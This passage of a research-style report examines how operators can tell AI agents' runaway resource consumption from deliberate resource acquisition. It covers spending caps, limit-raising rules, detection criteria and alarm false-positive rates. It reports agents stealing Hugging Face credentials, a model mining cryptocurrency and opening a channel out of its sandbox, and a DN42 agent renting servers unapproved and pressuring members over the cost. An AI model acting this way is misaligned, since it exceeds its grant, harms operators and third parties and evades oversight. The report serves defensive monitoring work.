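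The 50,000-token cap probably didn't cause the token savings, since the average run used only 7% of it. The agents with contracts also had half as many rounds available, and their prompts stated how much budget was left. Ye and Tan didn't test these changes separately. Telling a model its budget may well help, but they cite earlier work showing that models often exceed a tight budget set only in their instructions.

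The contract may also have lowered the agents' success rate. Agents solved 52.9% of the 70 problems with contracts and 60.0% without them. That difference of five problems could be chance (p = 0.13), but the test was too small to rule out a real effect.

The conservation law can also fail because of timing. In Khan's test, three sub-agents shared 60 units. The version that recorded spending only after each call used 69 units, and it overspent in all 30 runs. Four other versions never overspent in 30 runs each. Two used a lock, which lets only one agent at a time reserve units. The other two divided the budget among the agents before they started.

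Dividing a budget among agents in advance can leave each with too little to use. When three agents split 60 units, each received 20, less than the 31 it had to reserve for a call, so none did any work. With 100 units, each received 33 and all three finished.

The 30 out of 30 result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Khan set the model to answer with as little randomness as possible, which made the runs nearly identical. It shows that the fault is real, but not how often it occurs. The careless version would have stayed within a budget of 69 units or more, but only by luck.

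Khan's own tool moves the check to before the program runs. It is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject a program in which two agents try to spend the same budget. Khan acknowledges that a lock is just as safe, but a programmer can forget to add one. Most agent frameworks in Khan's catalogue use Python, which has no such compiler.

### What the providers offer

The provider's own cap still works if the host has a bug or a thief is using the key from another computer, cases where a limit in the host doesn't help. By late 2026, all four of the large providers considered here offered such a cap.

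| Provider | What the cap covers | Who sets it | What happens at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An organisation, a project or a single API key, per month | The customer, who has to switch on enforcement | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | An organisation, per month | Anthropic, for each standard tier; the customer can also set a limit | Requests stop |
| AWS | A project, per month | The customer, if AWS has given it access to the new feature | AWS pauses the project for the rest of the month |
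| Google Cloud | Chosen services within a project, per month | The customer | New requests stop within minutes |

According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a spending alert sends a notification but lets requests continue. A monthly limit stops requests only if the customer also turns on "Enforce a hard limit". Even then, spending can slightly exceed the limit, because the block on requests takes time to spread through OpenAI's systems. A cap on a single API key may be the most useful kind for agents, since an operator who gives each agent its own key can stop one without stopping the rest.

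Customers also have to check which spending a cap includes. A company with a shared ChatGPT workspace can set a monthly budget there, but that budget doesn't cover spending on OpenAI's API. The company might therefore cap its employees' chats and leave agents that run through the API without a limit.

A cap can also change without the customer doing anything. In May 2024, Willison (2024) welcomed a new OpenAI feature that rejected requests once a project had spent its monthly limit. A later post in OpenAI's developer forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes official wording that the same budgets were "soft" and that requests continued "without interruption". Users in another thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, remembered limits that had stopped their requests and couldn't find them any more. The current hard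 limits restore that protection, but anyone who set a budget in 2024 and forgot about it may have had no cap in the meantime.

Google Cloud introduced its spending caps in July 2026. AWS announced its own in September and at first released it to only some customers. Before these caps, a customer whose agent ran up charges overnight could expect little more than an email.

### Should hard caps be the default?

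The programmer Simon Willison thinks paid services should have hard budget caps by default. In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026), he argues that coding agents make it very easy to set up services that cost money, and that a warning sent at midnight is useless to someone who is asleep. Customers who want no cap could tick a box accepting responsibility for the charges.

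The usual objection to a hard spending cap is that a business doesn't want its website to fail when it reaches the cap. Willison expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more. That is surely right for a hobbyist and probably for a small company, but less clear for a company that takes payments or runs a hospital's booking system.

A spending cap is worth having if it saves more by stopping runaway agents than it loses by interrupting legitimate work. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month of a runaway agent, and that a cap would then save $10,000. The cap saves an average of $100 a month. If there is also a 5% chance each month that it interrupts legitimate work, it is worth having only if an interruption costs less than $2,000. An operator can make interruptions rare by setting the cap well above normal spending, but a runaway agent can then spend more before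 it stops.

The case for making caps the default is stronger than the case for requiring them. A default mostly affects people who never look at the setting, and they are also the least likely to watch their bills. Large companies have staff who can change the setting, but they can also leave usage uncapped by mistake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, mentions reports that Amazon spent $500 million on AI in one month after giving its staff access without usage caps.

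Hard caps create a new weakness. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an attacker who uses up a budget also stops the work that depended on it. If a whole company shares one monthly cap, a single stuck agent could shut down every other agent until someone raises the cap or a new month begins. Small caps on individual tasks and keys make this much less likely, and the company-wide cap then serves as a last resort.

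Stopping an agent can also leave a database half moved, or rented servers that still cost money. A cap on model spending would have stopped the agent that scanned a hobbyists' network, but the five oversized servers it had already ordered would have kept running. Warning the agent before it reaches the cap could reduce this problem. Ye and Tan give the example of a warning at 80% of the budget, which would leave the last 20% for saving its work and shutting down whatever it started.

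### Who may raise a limit?

How well a cap limits an agent's use depends on how easily the cap can be raised. Lichtenberg describes how Branden Jenkins, the chief executive who spent $1,000 on a weekend of coding, paid for his agent from a prepaid wallet. The wallet would have limited his spending, but he had set it to add another $1,000 from his card whenever it ran out. Most of his staff reach limits and have to ask for approval before they can spend more. Jenkins didn't, and he found out what he had spent only because he happened to look at his phone during dinner.

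A wallet that refills itself doesn't limit total spending. The agent can spend $1,000, then another $1,000, for as long as the card works. The owner agreed to this in advance, when he couldn't know whether the agent would be doing something useful when the money ran out.

Automatic upgrades have a similar flaw. Anthropic sorts customers into tiers with different spending and rate limits, and moves them up automatically as their usage passes certain thresholds. This is convenient for a growing business, but a runaway agent's usage looks like growth too, so the overspending itself could help qualify the account for a higher cap. According to AWS's *Rate limits*, customers who use Claude through AWS don't move up automatically and have to ask an Anthropic representative for higher limits. Other customers can protect themselves by setting their own limit below the one for their tier.

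Zhang and colleagues propose a general rule for conflicts between limits. The provider sets an outer limit, the company divides its budget among applications, and a user may set a tighter limit for one task. The lowest limit always applies:

effective limit = min(provider's limit, company's limit, user's limit)

Anyone given a resource limit may lower it, but may not raise it without asking whoever set it. An agent should rank below everyone else who sets limits, so it can divide its budget among sub-agents or stop early, but it has to ask for more.

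The rule needs technical enforcement as well. OpenAI lets people change a spending limit only if they have permission to manage the organisation's or project's settings. That offers little protection if the agent is using a browser where its owner is logged in as an administrator. Chen and colleagues keep the budgets, spending records and providers' passwords in a part of the system that the agent can't reach, and every model or tool call has to pass through it. Their guarantees hold only while that part of the system remains secure. An operator can't assume it will, because OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters in 2026.

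A person who approves increases can fail too. If the agent writes its own request, it may be wrong about how close it is to finishing, and a manager who receives fifty such requests a day may approve them all. The milestones in Zhang and colleagues' experiment avoided this by relying on the host's own checks. If the host also records who raised each limit and when, an increase that nobody approved will stand out even if the agent has used very little.

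## Can runaway consumption be told apart from resource acquisition?

Runaway consumption can sometimes be told apart from resource acquisition, but not by how much the agent uses. Zhang and colleagues tested a limit that stops an agent when its prompt grows by more than 10,000 tokens between one call and the next. A prompt might grow by 12,000 tokens because the agent opened a long error log that it needed, because a hostile tool padded its reply, or because the agent downloaded a list of other people's passwords. The limit would stop the agent in all three cases. But it wouldn't stop an agent that stole only one password, which adds perhaps 20 tokens.

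An alarm of this kind works on a series of numbers, so it treats two runs with the same numbers alike, whatever the agents were doing. Making it more sensitive doesn't help distinguish them. To learn why an agent used a resource, an operator needs to know what the agent did, what it was allowed to do and where the results went.

Six observable differences might help tell runaway consumption from resource acquisition. Researchers, AI companies or security organisations already use four of them in some form: whether the agent expands what it was granted, how it reacts to a limit, whether its task needs the extra resources, and who benefits. The other two are inferences from published cases: whether use stops when the task ends, and whether it stops when someone removes the input that provoked it.

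### Spending a grant or enlarging it

An operator can check whether an agent has acquired resources by comparing what it holds with what it was allowed to have. On a cloud account, the operator can find each new server in the provider's activity log and check the permission settings to see whether the agent could order one. For agents in general, the operator can use Ye and Tan's contracts, which list an agent's budgets and permitted skills. By this criterion, the OpenAI agents that took Hugging Face's credentials were clearly acquiring resources, because nobody had given them those credentials.

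The comparison is much less useful when the access granted is too broad. In the $14,000 theft of access keys, InfoQ reports that the keys gave full access to Bedrock, AWS's service for renting AI models. AWS had also removed the setting that controlled access to individual models in 2025, so all of them were switched on. The application needed only Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and its owners expected a bill under $100. A thief could use any model on the service without exceeding what the keys allowed.

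A strict comparison can also raise false alarms, because software often gains new access during routine work. Logging in to a service, for example, usually gives a program a new temporary token. An operator who counted every new credential as an acquisition would mostly find ordinary logins.

### When the task ends

An agent that gathers resources for some goal beyond its task has a reason to keep them once the task is done. The operator can find the time of the agent's last message in the host's log, then look for servers, background programs or charges that continue after it.

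The published cases suggest that resource use continuing after a task is done is only a weak sign of resource seeking. The background scripts that Ash left running were just waste. OpenAI's agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the right answers, but they thought the grader would check their method, so as far as they could tell the task wasn't over. An agent can also leave resources in use by accident, since rented servers keep running after it stops.

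The criterion misses some cases of resource acquisition too. If an agent takes over a stranger's computer to finish a job faster, it has acquired something nobody gave it, even if it leaves the computer when the job is done. The criterion also doesn't work for tasks that have no end, such as checking a web page every hour.

### What the agent does at a limit

When an agent reaches a resource limit, it can stop, ask for more, repeat the refused request, or find another way to get the resource. A stuck agent tends to repeat the request, while an agent set on getting the resource looks for another way. To tell these apart, an operator needs a log of each refusal and what the agent did next.

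This is probably the most useful of the six, and the one AI companies have studied most. Anthropic searched its records for workarounds and uses sandbox tests to measure how readily its models try to escape. Agents in the same situation can also react differently, as when some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face.

But a workaround is often legitimate, as when a website is down and the agent downloads the same public file from another site. The status code that a web server sends with a failed request helps tell the cases apart. A 503 means that the service is temporarily unavailable, so finding another route is resourceful. A 403 means that the server understood the request and won't allow it, so an agent that gets around it is ignoring a refusal. Khan describes payment services that send a 402 when an agent's wallet is empty. An operator whose log records only "failed"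 can't tell whether the agent ran into a fault, a prohibition or the end of its budget.

Quotas on a cloud account produce this kind of evidence before any money is spent. Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, points out that AWS checks quotas against each request rather than the bill, so it can refuse a server when an agent orders it. Suppose an account's quota is 16 virtual processors and an agent orders five servers with 48 each. AWS won't provide even one. To get all five, somebody has to request an increase to 240, and the reviewer can ask what the job needs them for.

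A request for a higher quota is better evidence than a bill because it includes an amount, and often a reason that the reviewer can compare with the task. But it is better evidence of need than of motive. A well-behaved agent should ask for more when it needs it, so a rise in requests could mean that the agents have become more careful, or only that the tasks have grown. An agent that wanted the processors for something else could also ask for them and give a plausible reason. A quota increase that nobody requested or approved is more worrying than a large request.

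Server quotas also miss a lot of waste because, as Kelly notes, they don't track what a particular run has already spent. An agent could leave one permitted server running for a year without reaching a limit.

### Does the task need the extra resources?

The developers of ROME used this criterion when they wrote that its tasks didn't require the mining or the remote-access channel. To apply it, a reviewer compares the task description with the record of the agent's tool calls. *Let It Flow* describes a similar review of practice runs collected for training. That review included checks for infinite loops and redundant operations, as well as checks that the agent's behaviour matched the intent of the task. A reviewer can therefore check for waste and off-task activity separately in the same review.

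It is tempting to assume that useful resources are innocent and useless ones are suspicious, but it's often the other way round. Most of what OpenAI's agents took helped them look for answers, while an agent that opens the same file fifty times gains nothing. Usefulness means little until it is combined with permission:

| | Within the grant | Beyond the grant |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps the task** | Ordinary work | Acquisition for the sake of the task |
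| **Doesn't help the task** | Runaway consumption | An accident, a habit or a goal beyond the task |

The most alarming cases, such as an agent stockpiling servers for later, would fall in the bottom right corner. Simple mistakes also fall there, such as when an agent misreads its instructions and takes over the wrong server.

An agent may also take a resource that it expects to help but that turns out to be useless. If it steals a password that doesn't work, it still took the password as a means to an end. A record of its tool calls shows the result more clearly than the expectation. The model's written reasoning might reveal what it expected, but this reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to motive, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

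### Who benefits?

Security teams already ask this about illicit cryptocurrency mining. MITRE's widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques has an entry called *Resource Hijacking*, which groups mining with three other abuses: selling a victim's network bandwidth, generating text messages for profit, and sending spam through a victim's cloud messaging service. These use up different resources, so monitoring any one resource would miss the other abuses. They belong together because in each case an outsider is using somebody else's systems.

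Mining is hard to recognise from processor use alone, because many legitimate jobs also keep a processor fully busy. On the servers that trained ROME, the training itself kept the GPUs busy. To trace the mining, the developers needed the firewall's records, which showed what kind of work was going on, and their own records, which showed which agent had started it.

This experience may not help much with stolen access to AI models. A thief who wants to mine has to set up machines, avoid detection and turn the computing into coins over several days, according to InfoQ. A thief with a key to a model service can resell the model calls straight away, without any machines. Those calls go to the same provider as the owner's calls, so an operator can't spot them by their destination, but could check which models the key is calling. In the $14,000 case, any call to a model other than Haiku would have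 been a reason to look closer.

An outsider can also benefit from an agent that still seems to be working normally. *LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hostile tool that diverts computing power without needing extra privileges. The operator's best chance of noticing is to compare the agent's work with what its user asked for and to check where the results go.

Knowing who gained doesn't establish what the agent was trying to do. If a malicious package caused ROME's mining, the package's author gained, but the agent may only have been trying to run some code. Cloud providers also earn money from runaway agents, but that isn't evidence that the agents are trying to benefit them.

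### Removing the input

To find out whether a particular web page or tool changed an agent's behavior, the operator has to save the agent's inputs, remove the suspicious one and run the task again, because no log can show what the agent would have done without it.

Yu and colleagues did something like this with the background job that never finished. Qwen finished normally once the changes to the job stopped, so the changes had kept it going. The same method ought to work for the attack in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), in which a tool's description causes an agent to keep writing code that fails. The agent uses computing power indefinitely and never completes the user's request. If the loop stopped when the owner removed the tool, that would suggest the tool had caused it.

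But finding the trigger doesn't reveal the motive. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent's message encouraged it. The agent might never have run the code without that message, but it was still acquiring access when it did. Faults that arise without an attacker have triggers too. The accounting agent's loop, for example, would presumably have stopped if somebody had corrected the bad value in the ledger.

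Agents also vary from run to run, so one quiet rerun proves very little. Suppose an agent misbehaves in a fraction q of its runs and the suspicious input has nothing to do with it. The chance that n reruns without the input are all quiet is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If an input has a 20% chance (q) of triggering the behavior in each run, a single rerun will miss it 80% of the time, and it takes 14 reruns without the behavior to bring the chance of wrongly ruling out the input below 5%. If q is 1%, it takes 299. ROME's security violations occurred intermittently, without a clear pattern, so its developers might have needed many reruns to tell whether any one input was responsible.

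### The agent that tried to scan DN42

DN42 is a private network where hobbyists practise with the technology that connects the internet's main networks. In May 2026 an AI agent tried to join it and ran up an AWS bill of $6,531. Lan Tian (2026) published an account, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, with extracts from the members' chat logs.

On 9 May an account called JertLinc3522 asked DN42's administrators for help. It described itself as "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted an index of the network. It wrote that its instructions prevented it from writing code in the registry, where new members sign up, and asked an administrator to do that part. It had until the following week, when the AWS key its user had given it would expire. Members told it to read the registration guide and get its owner's permission.

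*An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post written with AI assistance, retells the rest from Lan Tian's article. The owner gave permission, and the agent submitted a plan to scan the fd00::/8 address block every hour at 100 gigabits per second. It had chosen five large AWS servers, along with load balancers, which spread traffic between servers. In the plan, the agent called the scan "unobtrusive". Members' connections typically ran at 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second, so the scan would have run at 100 to 1,000 times their speed.

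DN42 members don't generally mind being scanned. Lan Tian explains that people who scan the network usually announce it on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable speed. This scan was also impossible to complete. The block contains 2¹²⁰ addresses, and one member estimated that checking just 2⁶⁴ of them would take on the order of a thousand years. At that rate, the full scan would have taken roughly 7 × 10¹⁹ years, and ten times as many servers would have made no practical difference.

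The agent rented the servers before anyone had approved the scan. It then reminded the members several times that the machines were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour".

By then the members thought the agent was malicious, and they quietly agreed to waste its tokens and its owner's money. They had it calculate how long the scan would take and gave it an opt-out procedure that led it to build a website listing each member's "DN42 Network Color and Happiness Level". One member sent it to a page of computer-generated nonsense meant to trap automated readers, but the agent reported that the page contained only random words.

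After about a day, the owner shut the agent down because of the charges on their card. About an hour later, according to Kelly, an email to DN42's mailing list gave the amount of the bill and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. The members refused. The owner later reported that AWS had reduced the bill, and explained that the agent had deployed the same template many times. A template is a file listing the servers and other services AWS should set up, so each deployment added another copy of them all.

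The explanation fits the size of the bill. If five servers running for 24 hours had accounted for all of it, each would have cost about $54 an hour, many times the normal price for a server of that size. Most of the money must have gone on the copies or other charges, such as network traffic.

InfoQ reports that the owner concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". The members banned the agent and decided that only real people could take part.

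### What the criteria make of it

DN42 is a hard case because it looks like hoarding. The agent rented far more computing power than it could use, kept it on standby and mentioned the cost to hurry people along. An observer who expected AI agents to seek resources could easily take this for resource seeking.

By the definitions used so far, though, it probably wasn't resource acquisition. The owner had given the agent full access to AWS, so it had permission to rent all of those servers. The owner clearly hadn't meant to spend $6,531, and promised that the next agent would get "only a restricted aws key". But this agent never met a spending limit, so nobody knows how it would have responded to one.

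It did meet another limit, the rule against writing code in the registry, and its reaction was hard to interpret. It first asked someone else to do what it wasn't allowed to do, which is a kind of workaround, though a very open one. But it also told the administrators about the rule, and when they sent it back to its owner, it asked for permission and got it, as a careful agent should.

The bill seems to come from two behaviours. The agent deliberately chose the five large servers to carry out the scan, which was foolish but permitted. The repeated deployments look more like a fault, since extra copies of the same servers did not help complete the scan. If each new deployment followed an error message, the agent was in a retry loop in which every attempt happened to rent more machines. If the agent decided each time that it needed more capacity, the case looks more like the resource acquisition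 that theorists predicted. AWS's activity log would record when each deployment happened, and the host's log would record what came just before it.

The busywork makes it even harder to tell who caused the spending. The agent seems to have rented its first servers before the members began wasting its time, so they probably didn't start the spending. But they may have prolonged it, because the servers cost money for every hour the conversation went on. The case therefore seems to have been emergent at first and partly induced later.

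The DN42 incident may not have happened as described. One member thought on the first day that the talk of deadlines sounded like a scam, and the episode did end with a request for money. Kelly points out that outsiders can't check the original messages, because the registry page requires a login and the email isn't in the public archive. Lan Tian's article gives the bill as both $6,531.30 and $6,531.10, a trivial difference, but the owner is the only source for the figure. It's also unclear from the record whether the owner had set up spending alerts, so the incident doesn't show that AWS's alerts failed.

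### Five cases side by side

The table applies the six criteria to DN42 and to four cases discussed earlier. The induced loop comes from *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*.

| | DN42 | Accounting agent | Induced loop | LeechHijack | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Did the agent enlarge its grant?** | Probably not, but the grant had no clear limit | No sign of it | No | No | Yes for the remote channel, unclear for the GPUs |
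| **Did use stop when the task ended?** (inferred) | The task had no end | The agent never finished | The agent never finished | Unclear | Unclear |
| **What did it do at a limit?** | Asked permission to write code, met no spending limit | Retried a failing tool, no spending limit reported | Kept rewriting failing code | Needed no extra privileges | Opened a way out of its sandbox |
| **Did the task need the extra resources?** | No, though the agent seemed to think so | No | No | No | No |
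| **Who benefited?** | Nobody obvious | Nobody | Nobody, unless the attacker wanted to cause harm | The attacker | Unknown |
| **Would use stop without the input?** (inferred) | Only partly | Probably | Probably | Probably | Unknown |
| **Most likely reading** | Runaway consumption, with some doubt | Runaway consumption | Induced runaway consumption | An outsider using the agent's grant | Ambiguous |

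DN42 and ROME remain ambiguous, for different reasons. DN42 is ambiguous mainly because the agent had permission to do nearly anything on AWS, so hardly anything it did there could count as taking more than it was given. Narrower permissions would have made the same behaviour much easier to classify. If the owner had allowed two small servers and the agent had found a way to rent thirty large ones, few people would call that waste rather than acquisition.

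According to *Let It Flow*, ROME opened the remote channel from the inside, which can get past a firewall that filters only incoming connections. The main doubt is about what the connection was for, and knowing that ROME gained it doesn't settle that. The case belongs somewhere in the right-hand column of the earlier table, which covers everything from a faulty package to a goal of the agent's own.

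LeechHijack is neither runaway consumption nor resource seeking by the agent, because the attacker is acquiring the resources. An operator who had to choose between those two diagnoses would be wrong either way, and might retrain or replace the model when the fix was to remove a tool.

The induced loop and LeechHijack are also easier to classify here than they would be in practice, because researchers built both attacks and knew the cause from the start. An operator would start with an unusual bill, or no sign at all, and would have to suspect a malicious tool before testing for one.

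Adding up the answers in a column wouldn't give a reliable score, because one clear answer can outweigh several doubtful ones. An agent that uses a stranger's password after its operator has told it not to has acquired access, even if it needed the access for its task, finished on time and cost a few cents. A thousand repeats of a permitted search are waste, however large the bill. The operator can tell these cases apart only if the log records which account took each action and which requests were refused.

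## Is runaway consumption an early warning of resource seeking?

None of the evidence discussed so far shows that runaway consumption is an early warning of resource seeking. There are reasons to expect agents that waste resources to take them more often, and reasons to expect the opposite. Even if the two were strongly linked, runaway consumption might not be a useful warning, because agents seem to take resources so rarely in ordinary work that most warnings would be false alarms.

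### What a precursor signal has to show

Runaway consumption is a useful early warning only if it comes before resource acquisition, makes it measurably more likely, and leaves enough time to act.

Runaway consumption can be a result of resource seeking and so come too late to warn of it. An agent that takes over a second machine and keeps it busy, for example, will use a lot of processor time because of the takeover. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal service weeks after staff had first seen an agent reach the internet without permission, so the overload couldn't have warned of the first unauthorised access. But it came 15 days before the alert that finally exposed the agents, so investigating it more closely might have limited the damage.

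Showing that waste makes acquisition more likely takes a comparison. Imagine 10,000 runs in which 10 agents take something nobody gave them, and 8 of those 10 waste resources first. That sounds like strong evidence, but it depends on how common waste is in all the other runs:

| Runs that contain waste | Acquisition rate with waste | Acquisition rate without waste | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 8 in 8,000 (0.1%) | 2 in 2,000 (0.1%) | 1 |
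| 1,000 | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) | 2 in 9,000 (0.02%) | 36 |

If every repeated command counts as waste, real agents may be closer to the top row. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the agent ran the same test command several times in a row in most tasks.

How much time an operator needs depends on who responds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. A warning that goes through this process may therefore have to come an hour before the acquisition. Copying a password takes seconds, so a loop that starts two minutes earlier wouldn't give a human reviewer enough time to act. An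 automatic cap could take effect in time, but an operator who learns of the loop from the next day's cloud bill would be too late.

A warning about a whole model leaves more time to act. Waste could appear in testing weeks before anyone deploys the model, which is long enough to retrain it or restrict its access. But findings about one model may not apply to its successor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

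None of the studies discussed so far followed the same models or deployments to see whether overconsumption led to resource acquisition. Bai and colleagues compared the token use of eight models, and Anthropic compared how readily its models escape from a sandbox. Neither set of results can show whether the wasteful models are also the ones that escape.

### Why there might be a link

Runaway consumption and resource seeking could both come from an objective that doesn't account for resource use. As the retry example showed, an agent with such an objective has a reason both to use up its budget and to look for more.

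Zhang and colleagues describe a related weakness that they call "local cost blindness". The agent chooses its next tool call based on the immediate task, while only the host tracks the total cost. Unless the host passes that total on, the model tends to choose whatever looks like progress at the moment.

An agent that overuses resources in this way may be unaware of how much it has used rather than indifferent to it. Overuse from ignorance is no reason to expect the agent to take resources it isn't allowed to have. If it cuts back as soon as the host shows it the running total, it probably didn't know. If it can see the total and carries on regardless, its overuse is better evidence of what it would do at a limit. Many hosts don't show agents the total, so runaway consumption on those hosts is weaker evidence.

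Training that rewards persistence could also produce both runaway consumption and resource acquisition. Suppose a job fails because the agent isn't allowed to read a file. An agent that doesn't give up could try to open the file 500 times, which is runaway consumption, or search the computer for someone else's password, which leads to acquisition. OpenAI found that training had reinforced attempts to look for hidden files and test the limits of tools, so training can strengthen the more worrying kind of persistence.

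Long-running agents provide some evidence for this. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, persistence helps such models solve difficult problems but gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after the model behaved in ways that existing tests hadn't captured. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

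But "more opportunities" could create a link between consumption and acquisition even if waste had nothing to do with it. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking something at each step, whatever it is doing. The chance that it does so at least once in N steps is

1 − 0.9999ᴺ

which is 0.5% for 50 steps and 4.9% for 500. Longer runs cost more, so expensive runs would contain more acquisitions. A productive run of 500 steps would be just as risky as a stuck one, though, and an operator could get the same warning by counting steps. To show that waste itself matters, a study would have to compare runs of similar length.

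### Why the link might be weak or reversed

Taking resources often requires skill, unlike getting stuck. An agent that opens the same file fifty times probably couldn't find a password, work out which service it belongs to and use it to rent a server. As models improve, they should get stuck less often and get better at acquiring resources. Waste could then fall from one generation to the next while acquisition rises, and an operator who took low waste as a good sign would be most reassured by the most capable model. The smaller models in *Just Do It!?* looked safer than they were for a similar reason.

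A capable agent that seeks resources also has reasons to spend little. A huge bill would attract attention, and the agent could then lose what it has taken. Once it can use somebody else's account, it also has less need to spend its operator's money. An alarm triggered by high consumption would then miss the agents that matter most.

So far this frugal agent is mostly theoretical. OpenAI's agents left many traces at Hugging Face. However, people are more likely to discover clumsy agents than careful ones, so the known cases can't rule out careful ones.

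ROME is also weak support for the hypothesis. *Let It Flow* reports that the developers' first signal came from the firewall, which detected the suspicious network activity itself, and "not from training curves". Monitoring GPU use more closely might have caught the mining, but only after it had begun, so it would not have predicted the misuse.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 agent sessions, and in exactly one of them the agent takes resources nobody gave it. An alarm for runaway consumption goes off in 90% of such cases and in 0.19% of harmless sessions. These figures are illustrative. The 0.19% is how often the growth limit that Zhang and colleagues tested misfired in short, harmless conversations, and they designed that limit to stop attacks, not to predict acquisition. The operator should expect

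true alarms = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

false alarms = 99,999 × 0.0019 ≈ 190

so only about one alarm in 200 would be real. The same calculation works with odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (0.9 ÷ 0.0019)

The alarm multiplies the odds of acquisition by about 474, but because they started at 1 to 99,999, they rise only to about 1 to 211. Nearly every alarm is therefore false, even though the alarm is strongly linked to acquisition.

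These assumptions are also generous. The 0.19% rests on only two misfires, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.7%, or roughly 20 to 700 false alarms. Long coding sessions would probably set off many more. The alarm can catch 90% of acquirers only if at least 90% of them waste resources first, which nobody has shown. If half of them do, and 5% of harmless sessions also set off the alarm, the operator would get 5,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.5 true ones.

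The alarm would be much more reliable where acquisition is common. In AISI's hacking exercise, the model went out of scope in about a fifth of runs, so with the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 99% of alarms would be real. But when the problem is that common, testers should be watching every run anyway.

An alarm that is rarely right can still be worth checking. If each check takes half an hour, 191 alarms take about 95 hours, which could be worthwhile if it prevents a break-in at another company. But somebody who has dismissed 200 false alarms may not read the next one carefully.

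AI reviewers can take over much of the reading. In OpenAI's system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the models it monitors. Counting tokens takes almost no compute by comparison, so a consumption alarm could be an easy additional way to flag sessions for the investigators. It would be worth adding only if it caught some cases that the detectors missed.

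### Adding a rarer sign

An operator can also combine the alarm with a check for behavior that is rare in harmless agents, such as trying to raise their own quota without being asked. Suppose, again only for illustration, that this happens in 30% of sessions with acquisition and 0.1% of harmless ones.

| What triggers a review | True cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
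| Runaway consumption alone | 0.9 | 190 | 0.5% |
| Attempt to raise a quota alone | 0.3 | 100 | 0.3% |
| Both, if harmless agents do them independently | 0.27 | 0.19 | 59% |
| Both, if 5% of the falsely flagged agents try to raise a quota | 0.27 | 9.5 | 3% |

Neither sign is reliable alone, but an agent that shows both could be more likely than not to be seeking resources. That depends heavily on the two signs being independent, which is doubtful. An agent stuck in a loop is more likely than others to reach its quota, so it has more occasions to try to raise it. The last row of the table allows for this, and the share of alarms that are real drops from 59% to about 3%. That is still about six times the share for consumption alone.

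Requiring both signs would also miss 73% of the real cases, while the consumption alarm alone would miss 10%. It would be safer to have a person check the sessions with both signs first and leave the others to automated review.

If an agent succeeds in raising its own quota without permission, it has already gained access to more resources. The attempt gives early warning only if the system blocks it, logs it and alerts someone before the agent finds another way around the limit.

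### What safety frameworks treat as warning signs

The large AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangers they look for and how they will respond. Two of OpenAI's frameworks mention acquiring resources as something a dangerous model could do, but neither treats wasteful consumption as a sign that a model is about to do so.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a category called Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, which includes a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and "acquire resources to maintain and scale its own operations". OpenAI puts this in its Research Categories, which it is still learning how to measure. The Tracked Categories, such as cybersecurity, have defined thresholds, and OpenAI tests for them at each covered deployment.

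For AI systems that improve themselves, the framework distinguishes early signs from late ones. The "leading indicator" is an agent that outperforms human research scientists, and the "lagging indicator" is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The framework has no leading and lagging indicators for the category that covers resource acquisition.

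OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its highest tier for loss of control describes a model that outperforms the best human experts and carries out detailed plans without being detected. For example, the model "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". An unusual bill would be unlikely to expose a model that good at avoiding detection. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

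The same document explains how OpenAI handles incidents under the California and EU rules. Staff may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press or a review of activity on or off OpenAI's platform. They then investigate and decide whether the law requires a report. The document doesn't list spending as a source, though automated monitoring could include it. The accounting agent's $50,000 bill would also fall far short of the examples in the document's definition of systemic risk, which involve more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Theft of computing power might qualify more easily, because OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be theft if a person did it.

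Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, includes an early-warning system based on what models can do. It defines critical levels of capability and sets "alert thresholds" below them. A model that reaches an alert threshold might reach the critical level before its next full assessment, so the warning is meant to leave time to prepare. None of the capability levels uses an agent's excessive consumption as a sign. The level for misalignment concerns a model that understands its situation well and can get around "basic oversight mechanisms". A limit on token use is among the most basic forms of oversight, so a consumption alarm would be least dependable for the models this level describes.

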